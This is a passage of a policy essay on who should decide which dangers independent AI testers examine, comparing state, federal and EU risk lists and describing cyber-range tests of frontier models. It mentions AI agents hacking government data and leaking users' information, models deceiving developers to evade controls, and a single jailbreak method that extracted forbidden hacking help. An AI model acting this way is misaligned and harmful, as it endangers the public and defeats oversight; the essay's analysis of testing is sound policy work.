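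New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has set up a state testing programme with less power and, so far, less secrecy. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute to it through a centre at Binghamton University. They will be able to study only what companies disclose publicly, so they won't find a danger that first appears in a model a company is still using internally, even if that danger is high on their list.

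### Standards bodies

A standards body gathers specialists to write requirements that other people apply. The best-known example, the International Organization for Standardization, aims for voluntary, consensus-based standards.

Independent testing has a good record with machines. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment, which was burning down buildings while its manufacturers insisted that it was safe. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, and The Korea Times offers it as a model for AI auditing. The comparison is useful but incomplete. Everyone in 1894 agreed that electrical equipment should not start fires, so the engineers could go straight to working out how to test it, whereas people still disagree about which AI misuses and failures testers should check for.

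A committee of specialists is well placed to say how to measure a model's help with a biological weapon, but it has no special insight into whether chatbots that encourage self-harm belong on the same list. If it tries to settle that by consensus, whoever is most willing to hold out will have a lot of power, and companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years. Jerry McNerney, the California state senator who wrote one of the state's new laws on testers, has called on nations and on companies such as Anthropic and Google to create standards committees, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The companies have knowledge that such committees need, but they would also be helping to set the standards they are tested against.

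Standards also take time to write. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique of California's frontier AI law, warns that slow standard-setting may not protect the public from unexpected dangers. Cato Institute testimony on AI bills in Massachusetts raises the concern that changes in the technology overtake evaluation criteria almost as soon as they are introduced. If both are right, a committee could spend two years on a standard and publish it too late to be useful.

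Companies have found the lack of standards useful in opposing state regulation. Google objects to the Massachusetts proposal because no testing standards exist, which leaves results and compliance uncertain, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress includes Google, is quoted in the report on SoylentNews complaining that the Illinois regime was "all liability and no standards". They have a point, because a company cannot prepare for a test that no one has defined. But if outside testing has to wait for complete standards, developers will go on using their own lists. Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with the criteria that evaluators can already measure reliably and adding obligations as methods improve.

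### Public assemblies

Members of the public seldom get to choose directly which dangers testers check for. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, worked with OpenAI on an exercise in which about a thousand Americans ranked AI risks. Most participants in such an exercise have no models or testing services to sell. A group chosen to resemble the population will also include people an expert panel wouldn't think to invite, such as a nurse or a warehouse worker, who may know about harms that never come up in a laboratory.

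An assembly differs from an ordinary poll if its members hear evidence and argue with one another before they vote. This matters because people who have barely thought about AI can say what frightens them but not much about how likely it is. Even after a weekend of briefings, assembly members would have to rely on experts to tell them whether a given model makes an engineered pandemic more likely. They are much better placed to say how they would weigh a small chance of mass death against many unfair hiring decisions, since nobody is an expert on that.

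The sponsor of an assembly can word the options to favour some answers, and can then ignore the answers it gets. OpenAI had no obligation to test for whatever the participants put first. A legislature could give an assembly more weight by asking it to rank the dangers in a draft list, and then requiring the agency in charge to explain publicly each departure from the ranking. The ranking would still not be binding, but the agency could not quietly drop a danger that the assembly had put near the top.

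### Two ways of dividing the work

Anthropic's 2024 proposal left the list to testers or "other trusted entities". Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work among separate groups. Lawmakers would define the risks and uses of AI that require outside evaluation, considering, for example, how severe and reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the people affected are, and whether existing oversight is adequate. Standards bodies would define the criteria and methods testers use. Testers would conduct the evaluations, and regulators, courts and insurers would decide how to act on the findings.

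The two proposals overlap, because a legislature could be one of Anthropic's trusted entities. They conflict if testers write a list that others must follow. Kalkar and colleagues rule this out because they worry that testers' own ideas about AI would determine which risks take priority. Another reason to rule it out is that a tester could add entries to a compulsory list to create demand for its own services, or drop an entry it has trouble testing for.

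The division Kalkar and colleagues propose is therefore clearly better on authority, but it is less clear that it would produce the list they want. They want testers to examine everyday harms as well as catastrophes. Yet when American lawmakers have defined the risks themselves, they have mostly chosen catastrophes, as in the Illinois law, the Massachusetts text and the FRONTIER Act. Anyone who wants lawmakers to choose has to accept that they may choose badly, or explain why these choices don't count. Kalkar and colleagues might reply that developers had too much influence over the bills. That is plausible, but it would be a reason to worry about leaving the choice to lawmakers at all. The four authors also have a stake, since two of them organise an initiative to test AI in real-world use, which would presumably benefit from a wider remit.

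Defining a risk is also hard to separate from defining the criteria for it. Suppose that lawmakers list "expert-level assistance" with biological weapons and leave a standards committee to decide what counts as expert. If the committee requires a model to match a virologist with twenty years of experience, it will pass models that a committee with a lower threshold would have caught. The choice would look technical, but it is a judgement about how much danger the public should tolerate. Companies promised at the Seoul summit to set such thresholds themselves. The AI Security Institute thinks governments have a significant role in setting them, and notes that 27 countries and the European Union recognised this at the same summit.

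Testers will also notice problems that nobody has listed. An evaluator who is checking a model's hacking skills may find that the model lies about what it has done, and she should be free to report it. Kalkar and colleagues allow for this by having testers record their plans before testing begins and separate the results of planned tests from those of further exploration in their reports. Testers could then bring a new danger to everyone's attention without being able to make other companies test for it.

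How much this disagreement matters depends on the consequences of a test result. Having several lists is probably good while developers can ignore them, but someone the public can remove should approve any binding list. The hard case is when a legislature should approve the list but doesn't, or approves a bad one.

### A slow or partisan legislature

Massachusetts has shown in 2026 how the first of these can happen. On July 8, its House voted 148 to 2 for an economic development bill that contained nothing about frontier AI. The Senate passed its own version with the testing requirement on July 24, and the two chambers appointed negotiators on July 30. The negotiators still had not agreed in early December, and the bill will lapse if the chambers don't pass a common text by January 5, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI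 evals*.

The delay could have little to do with AI. The Senate's bill had 365 outside policy sections, according to the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *MTF Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act* (2026). A Senate summary in EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* lists two-family zoning and safety rules for fast e-bikes alongside AI. A disagreement over zoning could therefore block the testing of models for biological weapons risks. The leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite. At that rate, each would have released about two during the negotiations.

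Lobbying has added to the uncertainty. Anthropic supports the Massachusetts requirement. Shopifreaks reported that OpenAI wrote to the negotiators in August urging them to copy Illinois, and later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. OpenAI may sincerely prefer one national rule, but it could also benefit from the wait for one.

Under the division of labour that Kalkar and colleagues propose, standards bodies and testers have nothing official to work from if the legislature fails to act. Developers and testers will then go on choosing which dangers to test for in private contracts, the arrangement that Kalkar and colleagues want to end. Anthropic's proposal does better here because a group of testers could publish a common list without waiting for anyone, and developers could start using it the next day.

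Other legislatures may also step in. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, said that states should not be doing this and that a federal approach would be best, but that Congress had left them no choice, according to the report on SoylentNews. Congress can move quickly. Obernolte and Trahan took only seven weeks to turn part of a discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, though. The discussion draft would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such an override would be fairly harmless if Congress had a good list of its own, but it would stop states like Illinois from making up for a weak one.

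Partisanship has so far been less of an obstacle than one might expect. The Illinois law passed by a wide margin, and the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the earlier federal draft, which looks more like a clash of interests than of parties. But mass death is an unusually easy subject for politicians to agree on. A majority could list "political bias" as a danger, define it as disagreement with the majority, and have licensed testers look for it.

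The division proposed by Kalkar and colleagues gives little protection against that, because under it testers are not supposed to decide which risks deserve attention. Anthropic's would let testers leave the entry out, but it would also let them leave out an entry they merely found unfashionable. It would be better to make testers run the test and let them object publicly. The Massachusetts amendment would already have evaluators state where they disagree with a developer's assessment of risk, and they could do the same for the legislature's choice of risks. A rule that every test apply equally to domestic and foreign models would also help, because a government would be less eager to write a loaded test if its own country's companies had to take it.

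A legislature can guard against its own slowness by passing a short statute while it is able to agree. The statute would name the broad dangers, set criteria for adding others, and let an agency add an entry temporarily. The agency would have to publish its reasons, except for details too dangerous to print. The entry would expire after perhaps a year unless the legislature confirmed it. This temporary power would fit with what Americans for Responsible Innovation wants, which is for federal experts to have legal authority to respond quickly when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Under such a statute, the Commerce Department could still have acted against Anthropic's models on June 12, provided it told the public which danger it was responding to.

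## Choosing what goes on the list

Several bodies have already written lists, and comparing them is a better start than brainstorming everything AI might do wrong. Four of the lists come from a state legislature, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission, two American senators, and an AI developer.

California's legislature wrote its list into SB 53, the frontier AI law it passed in September 2025, as a definition of "catastrophic risk". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it must always assess four "specified" risks, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Their bill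 would create a federal testing programme and defines a set of "adverse AI incidents". The most recent list is in a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June on what governments should require of companies like itself.

| Danger | SB 53 | EU Code | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help | Yes | Only as "weaponization" by foreign adversaries or terrorists | Yes |
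| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help | Yes | Only as "weaponization" by foreign adversaries or terrorists | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, if no human meaningfully oversees the model | Yes | Threats to critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, and scheming | Yes |
| Automated research | No | A capability to consider, not a specified risk | No | Yes, in key domains |
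| Large-scale manipulation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Discrimination and civil liberties | No | Non-discrimination is an example to consider | Civil liberties | No |
| Competition and jobs | No | Economic security is an example to consider | Yes | No |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No fixed number | No fixed number | "Significant" death, injury or damage |

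All four lists include loss of control, and all cover at least some weapons and some attacks on computer systems, but the lists are not very independent of each other. SB 53 followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for California's governor. Anka Reuel, who contributed to that report, was also a vice-chair for the part of the EU Code that contains the risk list. Two other leaders of that part, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, reviewed a draft of the California report. Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. These connections are not improper, since few people know the subject well, but they make the agreement weaker evidence that the lists chose the right risks.

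The lists also define some shared headings differently. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital network in which a criminal closely directs the model would seem to fall outside that clause, however much damage it did. The EU and Anthropic entries have no such condition. Two testers could therefore both report that they had checked for "cyberattacks" after looking for different things.

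Anthropic's list has become narrower. Its 2024 post mentioned election integrity and harmful discrimination, which are not among the four categories of 2026. The post never said they belonged in the "narrow and serious" set, so this isn't quite a reversal. Anthropic later floated a draft bill in Congress that was narrower still. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill would let the government act only on an "imminent" catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, with a minimum of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It leaves out automated research, the fourth category in June.

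### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Anthropic wants Congress to follow California's definition, and the Massachusetts Senate's 2026 bill contains a very similar one. The enacted California text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident involving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. The Massachusetts bill lists the same kinds of conduct. SB 53 names the crimes as murder, assault, extortion and theft.

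The legislature excluded lawful federal activity, as the Massachusetts bill also does. It also excluded risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model's contribution was not material.

An earlier version of the bill set the floor at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and legislators later halved it. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be clear about what they want a threshold to achieve before they design one. That is fairly easy for SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, which spares smaller companies the heavier duties. It is much harder for a number of deaths, because a floor of 40 or 200 would keep out ordinary accidents just as 50 does.

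The words "single incident" probably exclude more than the number does. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in a year, the toll would be four times the floor, but no single incident would come near it. Similarly, if a model acting on its own defrauded 100,000 people of $11,000 each, the total would be $1.1 billion, but people could dispute whether that was one incident or 100,000.

Some of the wording came from bargaining. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists how legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, merged the separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk", and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Even when no one is injured, a developer must still report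 a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

### How discrimination left the EU's main list

The EU's list began more openly. The Commission's AI Office picked thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, then 354 and 336 to surveys on the first two drafts. The chairs also held workshops for model providers, which gave developers a separate way to give input.

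The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the same chairs, listed five risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; large-scale harmful manipulation; loss of human oversight; and large-scale illegal discrimination. For discrimination, the drafters left out intentional misuse and had in mind models that feed high-stakes automated decisions about large numbers of people, and models that pass illegal patterns on to the many products built with them.

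The drafters also published the considerations behind their choice. Some came from the AI Act itself, such as whether a risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities". Others were about whether the harm could spread quickly, set off further harms or prove irreversible, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. The rest were practical: whether major international bodies already recognised the risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether someone had shown that this was possible. These practical considerations are reasonable, but they all favour dangers that already have a research community over new or neglected ones.

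The second draft made discrimination a compulsory entry, but the final version, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists "non-discrimination" only as one of many examples, alongside public mental health and non-human welfare. Developers must draw on these examples when they compile possible risks, but they then decide which ones their model poses at a systemic level, so they now decide whether to include discrimination. For the four specified risks, developers must also define measurable tiers of danger, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

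The chairs gave no specific reason for this in their opening statement to the third draft or their statement on the final text, but the latter contains a principle that would explain it. They wrote that the Act defines a systemic risk, at its core, as one specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This was one consideration among many in the second draft, and it is an "essential" characteristic in the final text. Discrimination fits the test poorly because a mediocre model can screen job applicants unfairly. The second draft already traced discrimination to models' "propensities", whereas it tied manipulation to high-impact capabilities such as persuasion.

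This is a decent argument, but the Act does not require anyone to accept it. The same definition also mentions effects on fundamental rights and effects due to a model's reach. If thousands of employers build on one model, a bias in that model can spread further than a bias in any one employer's software. Employers are also likely to trust more capable models with more consequential decisions, so advances in capability could make discrimination worse even if they did not originally cause it. The drafters had a better case for handling discrimination elsewhere than for treating it as a lesser harm.

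In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every developer, including those who never sign the Code. The Office therefore suggested that the list might ultimately belong in its own guidelines, which would have taken the choice away from the independent chairs.

### The case for a short list

If a bank's model turns down applicants because of their race, a regulator can fine the bank, a court can order compensation and the developer can retrain the model. These remedies come too late to prevent harm to the first victims, but they protect later ones. An engineered pandemic might leave no comparable chance to learn. Anthropic chose its four categories because it thinks the harm would be severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term. Testing before release is most valuable for harms like these, because waiting for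 victims would be reckless. For common harms, records of what has happened to people will often be better evidence than anything a tester can simulate.

A longer list also tends to make the testing less precise. Everyday harms usually depend on how someone uses a model, so a tester has to examine the whole product and the people around it. Reuel told NPR that broadening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds many more sources of variance. If a hiring product gives unfair results, the cause could be the model, the employer's instructions to it or how recruiters read its scores.

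The argument about small firms is weaker than it used to be, because recent lists mostly exempt start-ups. Anthropic proposes covering a developer only if its models exceed a certain amount of training computation and it also passes one of two financial thresholds, $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. The chairs of the EU Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to deal with systemic risk. But the argument could regain its force if the Act's computing threshold, which once covered a handful of models, covers hundreds within a few years, as the chairs warned it might.

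Short lists may also leave less room for abuse, though this depends on precise wording rather than the number of entries. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill refers to "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, and an official who disliked a company could apply that description to almost any successful AI product it sold. "Expert-level assistance" with a nerve agent is harder to stretch. But a longer list could include illegal discrimination, which a legislature could define fairly precisely because courts have applied the concept for decades. "Loss of control" is on every short list, even though it is among the vaguest terms in the field.

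### The case for a longer one

Critics have argued the opposite since the American government's testing body was new. In March 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, looked at the working groups for a consortium meant to support that body. Most seemed to concern a narrow set of issues, such as chemical and radiological weapons. In *Ensuring NIST’s AI Safety Institute Consortium Lives Up to its Potential*, CDT objected that privacy invasion, discrimination and systems that do not work "remain unsolved challenges". It also warned that organisations able to send several people to every meeting could crowd out public interest groups with fewer staff.

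Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, told Congress that AI was already causing large-scale damage, and cited election deepfakes, child sexual abuse material, automated discrimination, workplace surveillance and fraud. The EU Code doesn't list any of these by name as a specified risk, although large-scale election interference could count as manipulation. Most would also fall outside SB 53, because they harm people in separate incidents and the victims usually survive.

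Kalkar and colleagues, who think a catastrophe-only list follows developers' priorities, also argue that if the money goes into tests for frontier developers, testers will become good at answering developers' questions and poorly equipped to answer anyone else's. That seems plausible, since people trained in one kind of test tend to go on finding uses for it. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know how AI affects their staff and customers. An employer won't learn much from testing the model alone, because the same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an independent evaluation.

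Supporters of a short list can reply that a priority is not wrong just because it came from developers, who might worry about biological weapons because they have seen what their models can do. The industry was also divided over SB 53, which Anthropic supported and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed. Some of the feared behaviour has already happened. Kalkar and colleagues themselves begin with a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents hacked into government data, swarmed into outside repositories and leaked users' information. None was a catastrophe, but they make it harder to dismiss loss of control as something developers imagined.

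The reply gives a reason to keep the catastrophic entries, but no reason to leave the others off. Irreversibility alone can't justify leaving them off, because a suicide is as irreversible for the person and the family as a death in a pandemic. The pandemic is different because society as a whole might not recover, and whoever writes a short list should say that this is what they mean by irreversible.

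Both sides also claim to be protecting the public from capture. Supporters of short lists fear that large firms would welcome a long set of duties that smaller rivals couldn't afford. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that CDT also warned of capture and "regulatory moats" in a September paper, and noted that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk. A large company might well prefer a few tests that it already runs, especially if passing them makes its product look safe in every respect. The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has captured it.

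### Separate lists for separate testers

Having more than one list would resolve much of the dispute. Specialists in biology, hacking and model behaviour could test frontier models for a few catastrophes before release. Other testers could examine products in use, with a different list for each sector. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a tutoring product built on a frontier model. They would have a tester who understands both AI and education evaluate it, and the findings would go to schools, teachers and parents as well as the companies. This tester would not need expertise in biology.

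EU law already partly divides the work. The AI Act has rules for high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, and other rules for the most advanced models. Anthropic's framework would allow a similar division, because it says that a federal law on catastrophic risk should not displace state laws on other matters.

This solution has two problems. The first is that the second list may never arrive. Catastrophes attract money and political attention, and legislators who have passed one AI law may feel that they have done their part. The second is that harms don't divide neatly between the lists. A tester who finds that a hiring product favours men may need to know how the developer trained the underlying model, and the employer can't supply that information. Kalkar and colleagues recount that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system,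 and failed to give state auditors credible, complete and timely data. They propose requiring developers to share what they know with the testers of products built on their models. Without such a duty, separate lists could leave each tester blaming a part of the system that someone else was supposed to examine.

New York City has tried a dedicated list with one common harm on it, through a 2021 law that requires AI hiring tools to be audited for bias. According to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. It covers tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, so an employer could argue that its recruiters make the real decisions and only glance at the software's scores.

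Critics of catastrophe-only lists can't assume that adding discrimination would protect anyone, since New York did add it and employers found little reason to change. The example gives little support to short lists either, because SB 53's cyberattack clause has a similar weakness. An exemption that depends on human involvement rewards companies, or criminals, for keeping a human nominally involved. Whoever writes an entry should ask which of the worst offenders could truthfully say it does not apply to them.

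### Ranking a rare disaster against a steady harm

Even with separate lists, someone has to divide money and skilled people between them. In a 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted the concrete, common risks of automated decisions with frontier risks that were then "speculative and remote" but possibly catastrophic, and asked how the legislature should weigh the two.

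Suppose one danger has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and another kills 100 people every year, one at a time. The expected toll is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, so for the rare disaster it is 1/10,000 × 1,000,000, or 100 deaths a year, the same as for the steady harm. Someone who cares only about expected deaths should be indifferent between them.

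Few people are indifferent, and those who aren't can have quite different reasons. The table changes one assumption at a time, and all its numbers are invented too.

| Assumption | Rare disaster, yearly score | Steady harm, yearly score | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1-in-10,000 chance, every death counts equally | 100 | 100 | The starting point |
| The chance is really 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Evidence, in principle |
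| The chance is really 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | Evidence, in principle |
| Deaths in one large incident count for more | 398 | 100 | A value judgement |
| Deaths in one large incident count for less | 25 | 100 | A value judgement |
| Only incidents with more than 50 deaths count | 100 | 0 | A value judgement |

The fourth and fifth rows raise the number of deaths in each incident to a power before multiplying by the probability. With a power of 1, every death counts equally. A power of 1.1 makes the disaster count about four times as much as the steady harm, and a power of 0.9 makes it count about a quarter as much. The steady harm stays at 100 because its victims die one at a time, and 1 raised to any power is 1. No experiment could determine the correct power. The last row works like SB 53's floor, which gives the steady harm no weight, however long it continues.

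Evidence could in principle settle how likely a disaster is, but the most obvious evidence, a run of years without one, is nearly useless. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. After ten years without a disaster, they should still give the higher figure a probability of about 49.8%. Their best estimate of the toll also stays close to 505 deaths a year, the average of 1,000 and 10, and nearly all of it comes from the higher figure. This helps explain why people who agree that a disaster is unlikely can still disagree about whether to test for it.

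Tests can supply better evidence about the steps that lead to a disaster. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 describes an early classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The result was useful, but it did not show how many people want to start a pandemic or how many of them would fail later in the laboratory. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining observed harms with modelling, simulation and historical comparison. This is sensible as long as policymakers remember that modelled probabilities depend partly on assumptions.

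Evidence can also help show how much harm a test would prevent. The expected toll leaves this out, and people who argue about which danger is worse can easily miss it. Suppose testing and the safeguards that follow would cut the rare disaster's probability by a tenth and the steady harm by half. Testing for the disaster would save 10 expected lives a year and testing for the steady harm would save 50, even though the two dangers have the same expected toll. If a competent regulator were already reducing the steady harm, testing for it might save only two more lives a year, and testing for the disaster would save more.

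Real choices are harder than this because many harms on the longer lists do not kill anyone. No experiment can show how many unfair job rejections are as bad as one death, or whether a harm is worse when it falls on the same group every year. List-writers should therefore publish their estimates of how likely each harm is and how much of it testing would prevent separately from the weights they give to different harms. A virologist could then dispute the estimates, and a civil rights group the weights, without either having to take a position on the other question.

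## Turning a listed risk into a test

An entry such as "cyberattacks" gives a tester very little guidance. Someone still has to decide which attackers and victims to imagine, which tasks to set the model, how hard to try to get it to complete them, and what result would be alarming. Each choice involves a value judgement, so a legislature can vote for an entry and still leave whoever writes the test to decide most of what it means.

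### A simulated break-in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than the earlier range, The Last Ones, and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Two OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

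The setup supports a narrower conclusion than that AI can now break into any well-protected company. A fault in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had no passwords, but in effect they started inside the network. The network ran automated protection software, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they worked badly in the simulation.

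Other parts of the setup probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI thought a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It called its findings a "floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That is a fair description of what the models can do in a network like this one, but the network still differs from a real company's. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

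### Choosing the attack

A test-writer normally starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack whom and how. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to design its tests around specific pathways from a model's abilities to real harm. If the threat is a beginner, for example, the tester should prompt the model as a beginner would. Zero Energy concerns a model that attacks alone, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That focus fits SB 53's definition of a cyberattack better than it fits the EU's broader entry.

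The choice of victim matters as much. A model that can break into a poorly protected clinic but not a hardened research company would fail the Zero Energy range, so a test-writer who used only that range would be excluding attacks on the clinic from the listed risk. Outsiders may have trouble challenging such a choice, because detailed threat models often contain sensitive information about real attackers.

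The tester also has to choose which skills to measure. Someone who cares most about power cuts would want a different test from someone who cares most about stolen data. AISI has found that models' performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the relevant skill. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not finish it, but it got stuck in the sections involving ordinary office computers, so the result showed little about its ability to sabotage machinery.

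The tasks can be short puzzles or whole attacks. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. These tasks are easy to score, but they test skills in isolation. The Last Ones, a simulated attack, has 32 steps, from scouting a network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, but the simulated network was weakly defended, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

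Zero Energy took five months to build, and models beat it the first time AISI used it. Making a test this realistic means that the public waits longer for an answer and testers cover fewer kinds of attack.

GPT-6 Astra did worse on another tester's tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but solved none in the top "Elite" category. A regulator could therefore truthfully say either that GPT-6 Astra beat one tester's hardest test in every run it completed, or that it failed all of another tester's hardest challenges.

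### Deciding how hard to push

Testers call drawing out what a model can do "elicitation". They can give the model tools, let it retry after a failure, or let it work for longer. They measure how long it works in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. Larger token budgets substantially improved performance in several fields, including hacking, and newer models reached higher scores at large budgets. A tester who keeps the same small budget every year may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

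In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million tokens, the limit in its harder capture-the-flag tests, it would have cut off at least half the runs before the model finished. Testers who set a token limit are making an assumption about how much money and time attackers have, and a criminal gang can certainly afford $168.

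The choice between an average and a best result has a similar effect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. On average it reached step 17 of 32, well behind the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The average is useful for ranking models, but the one success matters more to a potential victim, because an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one to work.

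### What attackers could do anyway

The most direct way to measure how much danger a model adds is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others use existing tools, such as internet search. These studies are slow, and their results depend on whether the participants are novices or professionals. A high test score does not measure the added danger. For example, comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy shows progress in AI, but not how many attacks people could carry out only with a model's help.

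The tester must also decide whether "existing tools" include other AI models. If they do, each release may look like a small step beyond the last, even when ten releases together have greatly expanded what criminals can do. If they don't, a developer may have to hold back a model for abilities that anyone can already get from a competitor. Which abilities are already available can change quickly. Haigh cited reporting by AISI that open-weight models lag the most advanced ones by four to six months, and expected hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to become available in open models during 2027.

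### Where danger begins

AISI wants to define in advance which results would put a model above a threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy seems relevant mainly to the second route, since it is one simulated network rather than many real ones. Even then, people can disagree about how new the attack must be and how hardened the target must be.

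After preliminary tests, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. This standard is cautious because it treats a doubtful result as a warning. If OpenAI had instead required proof that Astra was Critical, the same doubt would have counted in the model's favour. Someone has to decide which way doubt should count, because no experiment can settle that. Someone also has to convert hacking scores into the deaths and dollars used in legal definitions of catastrophe, which is difficult.

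### With and without safeguards

AISI disabled the Astra models' safeguards, so its result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. Both matter, but capability matters more if attackers can bypass the safeguards or remove them from a downloaded model. OpenAI reported that when testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the average refusal rate doesn't show much about how the safeguards would hold up against a skilled attacker who finds a weakness and reuses it. When AISI's experts tested the earlier GPT-5.5, they found a single method that got forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had given them.

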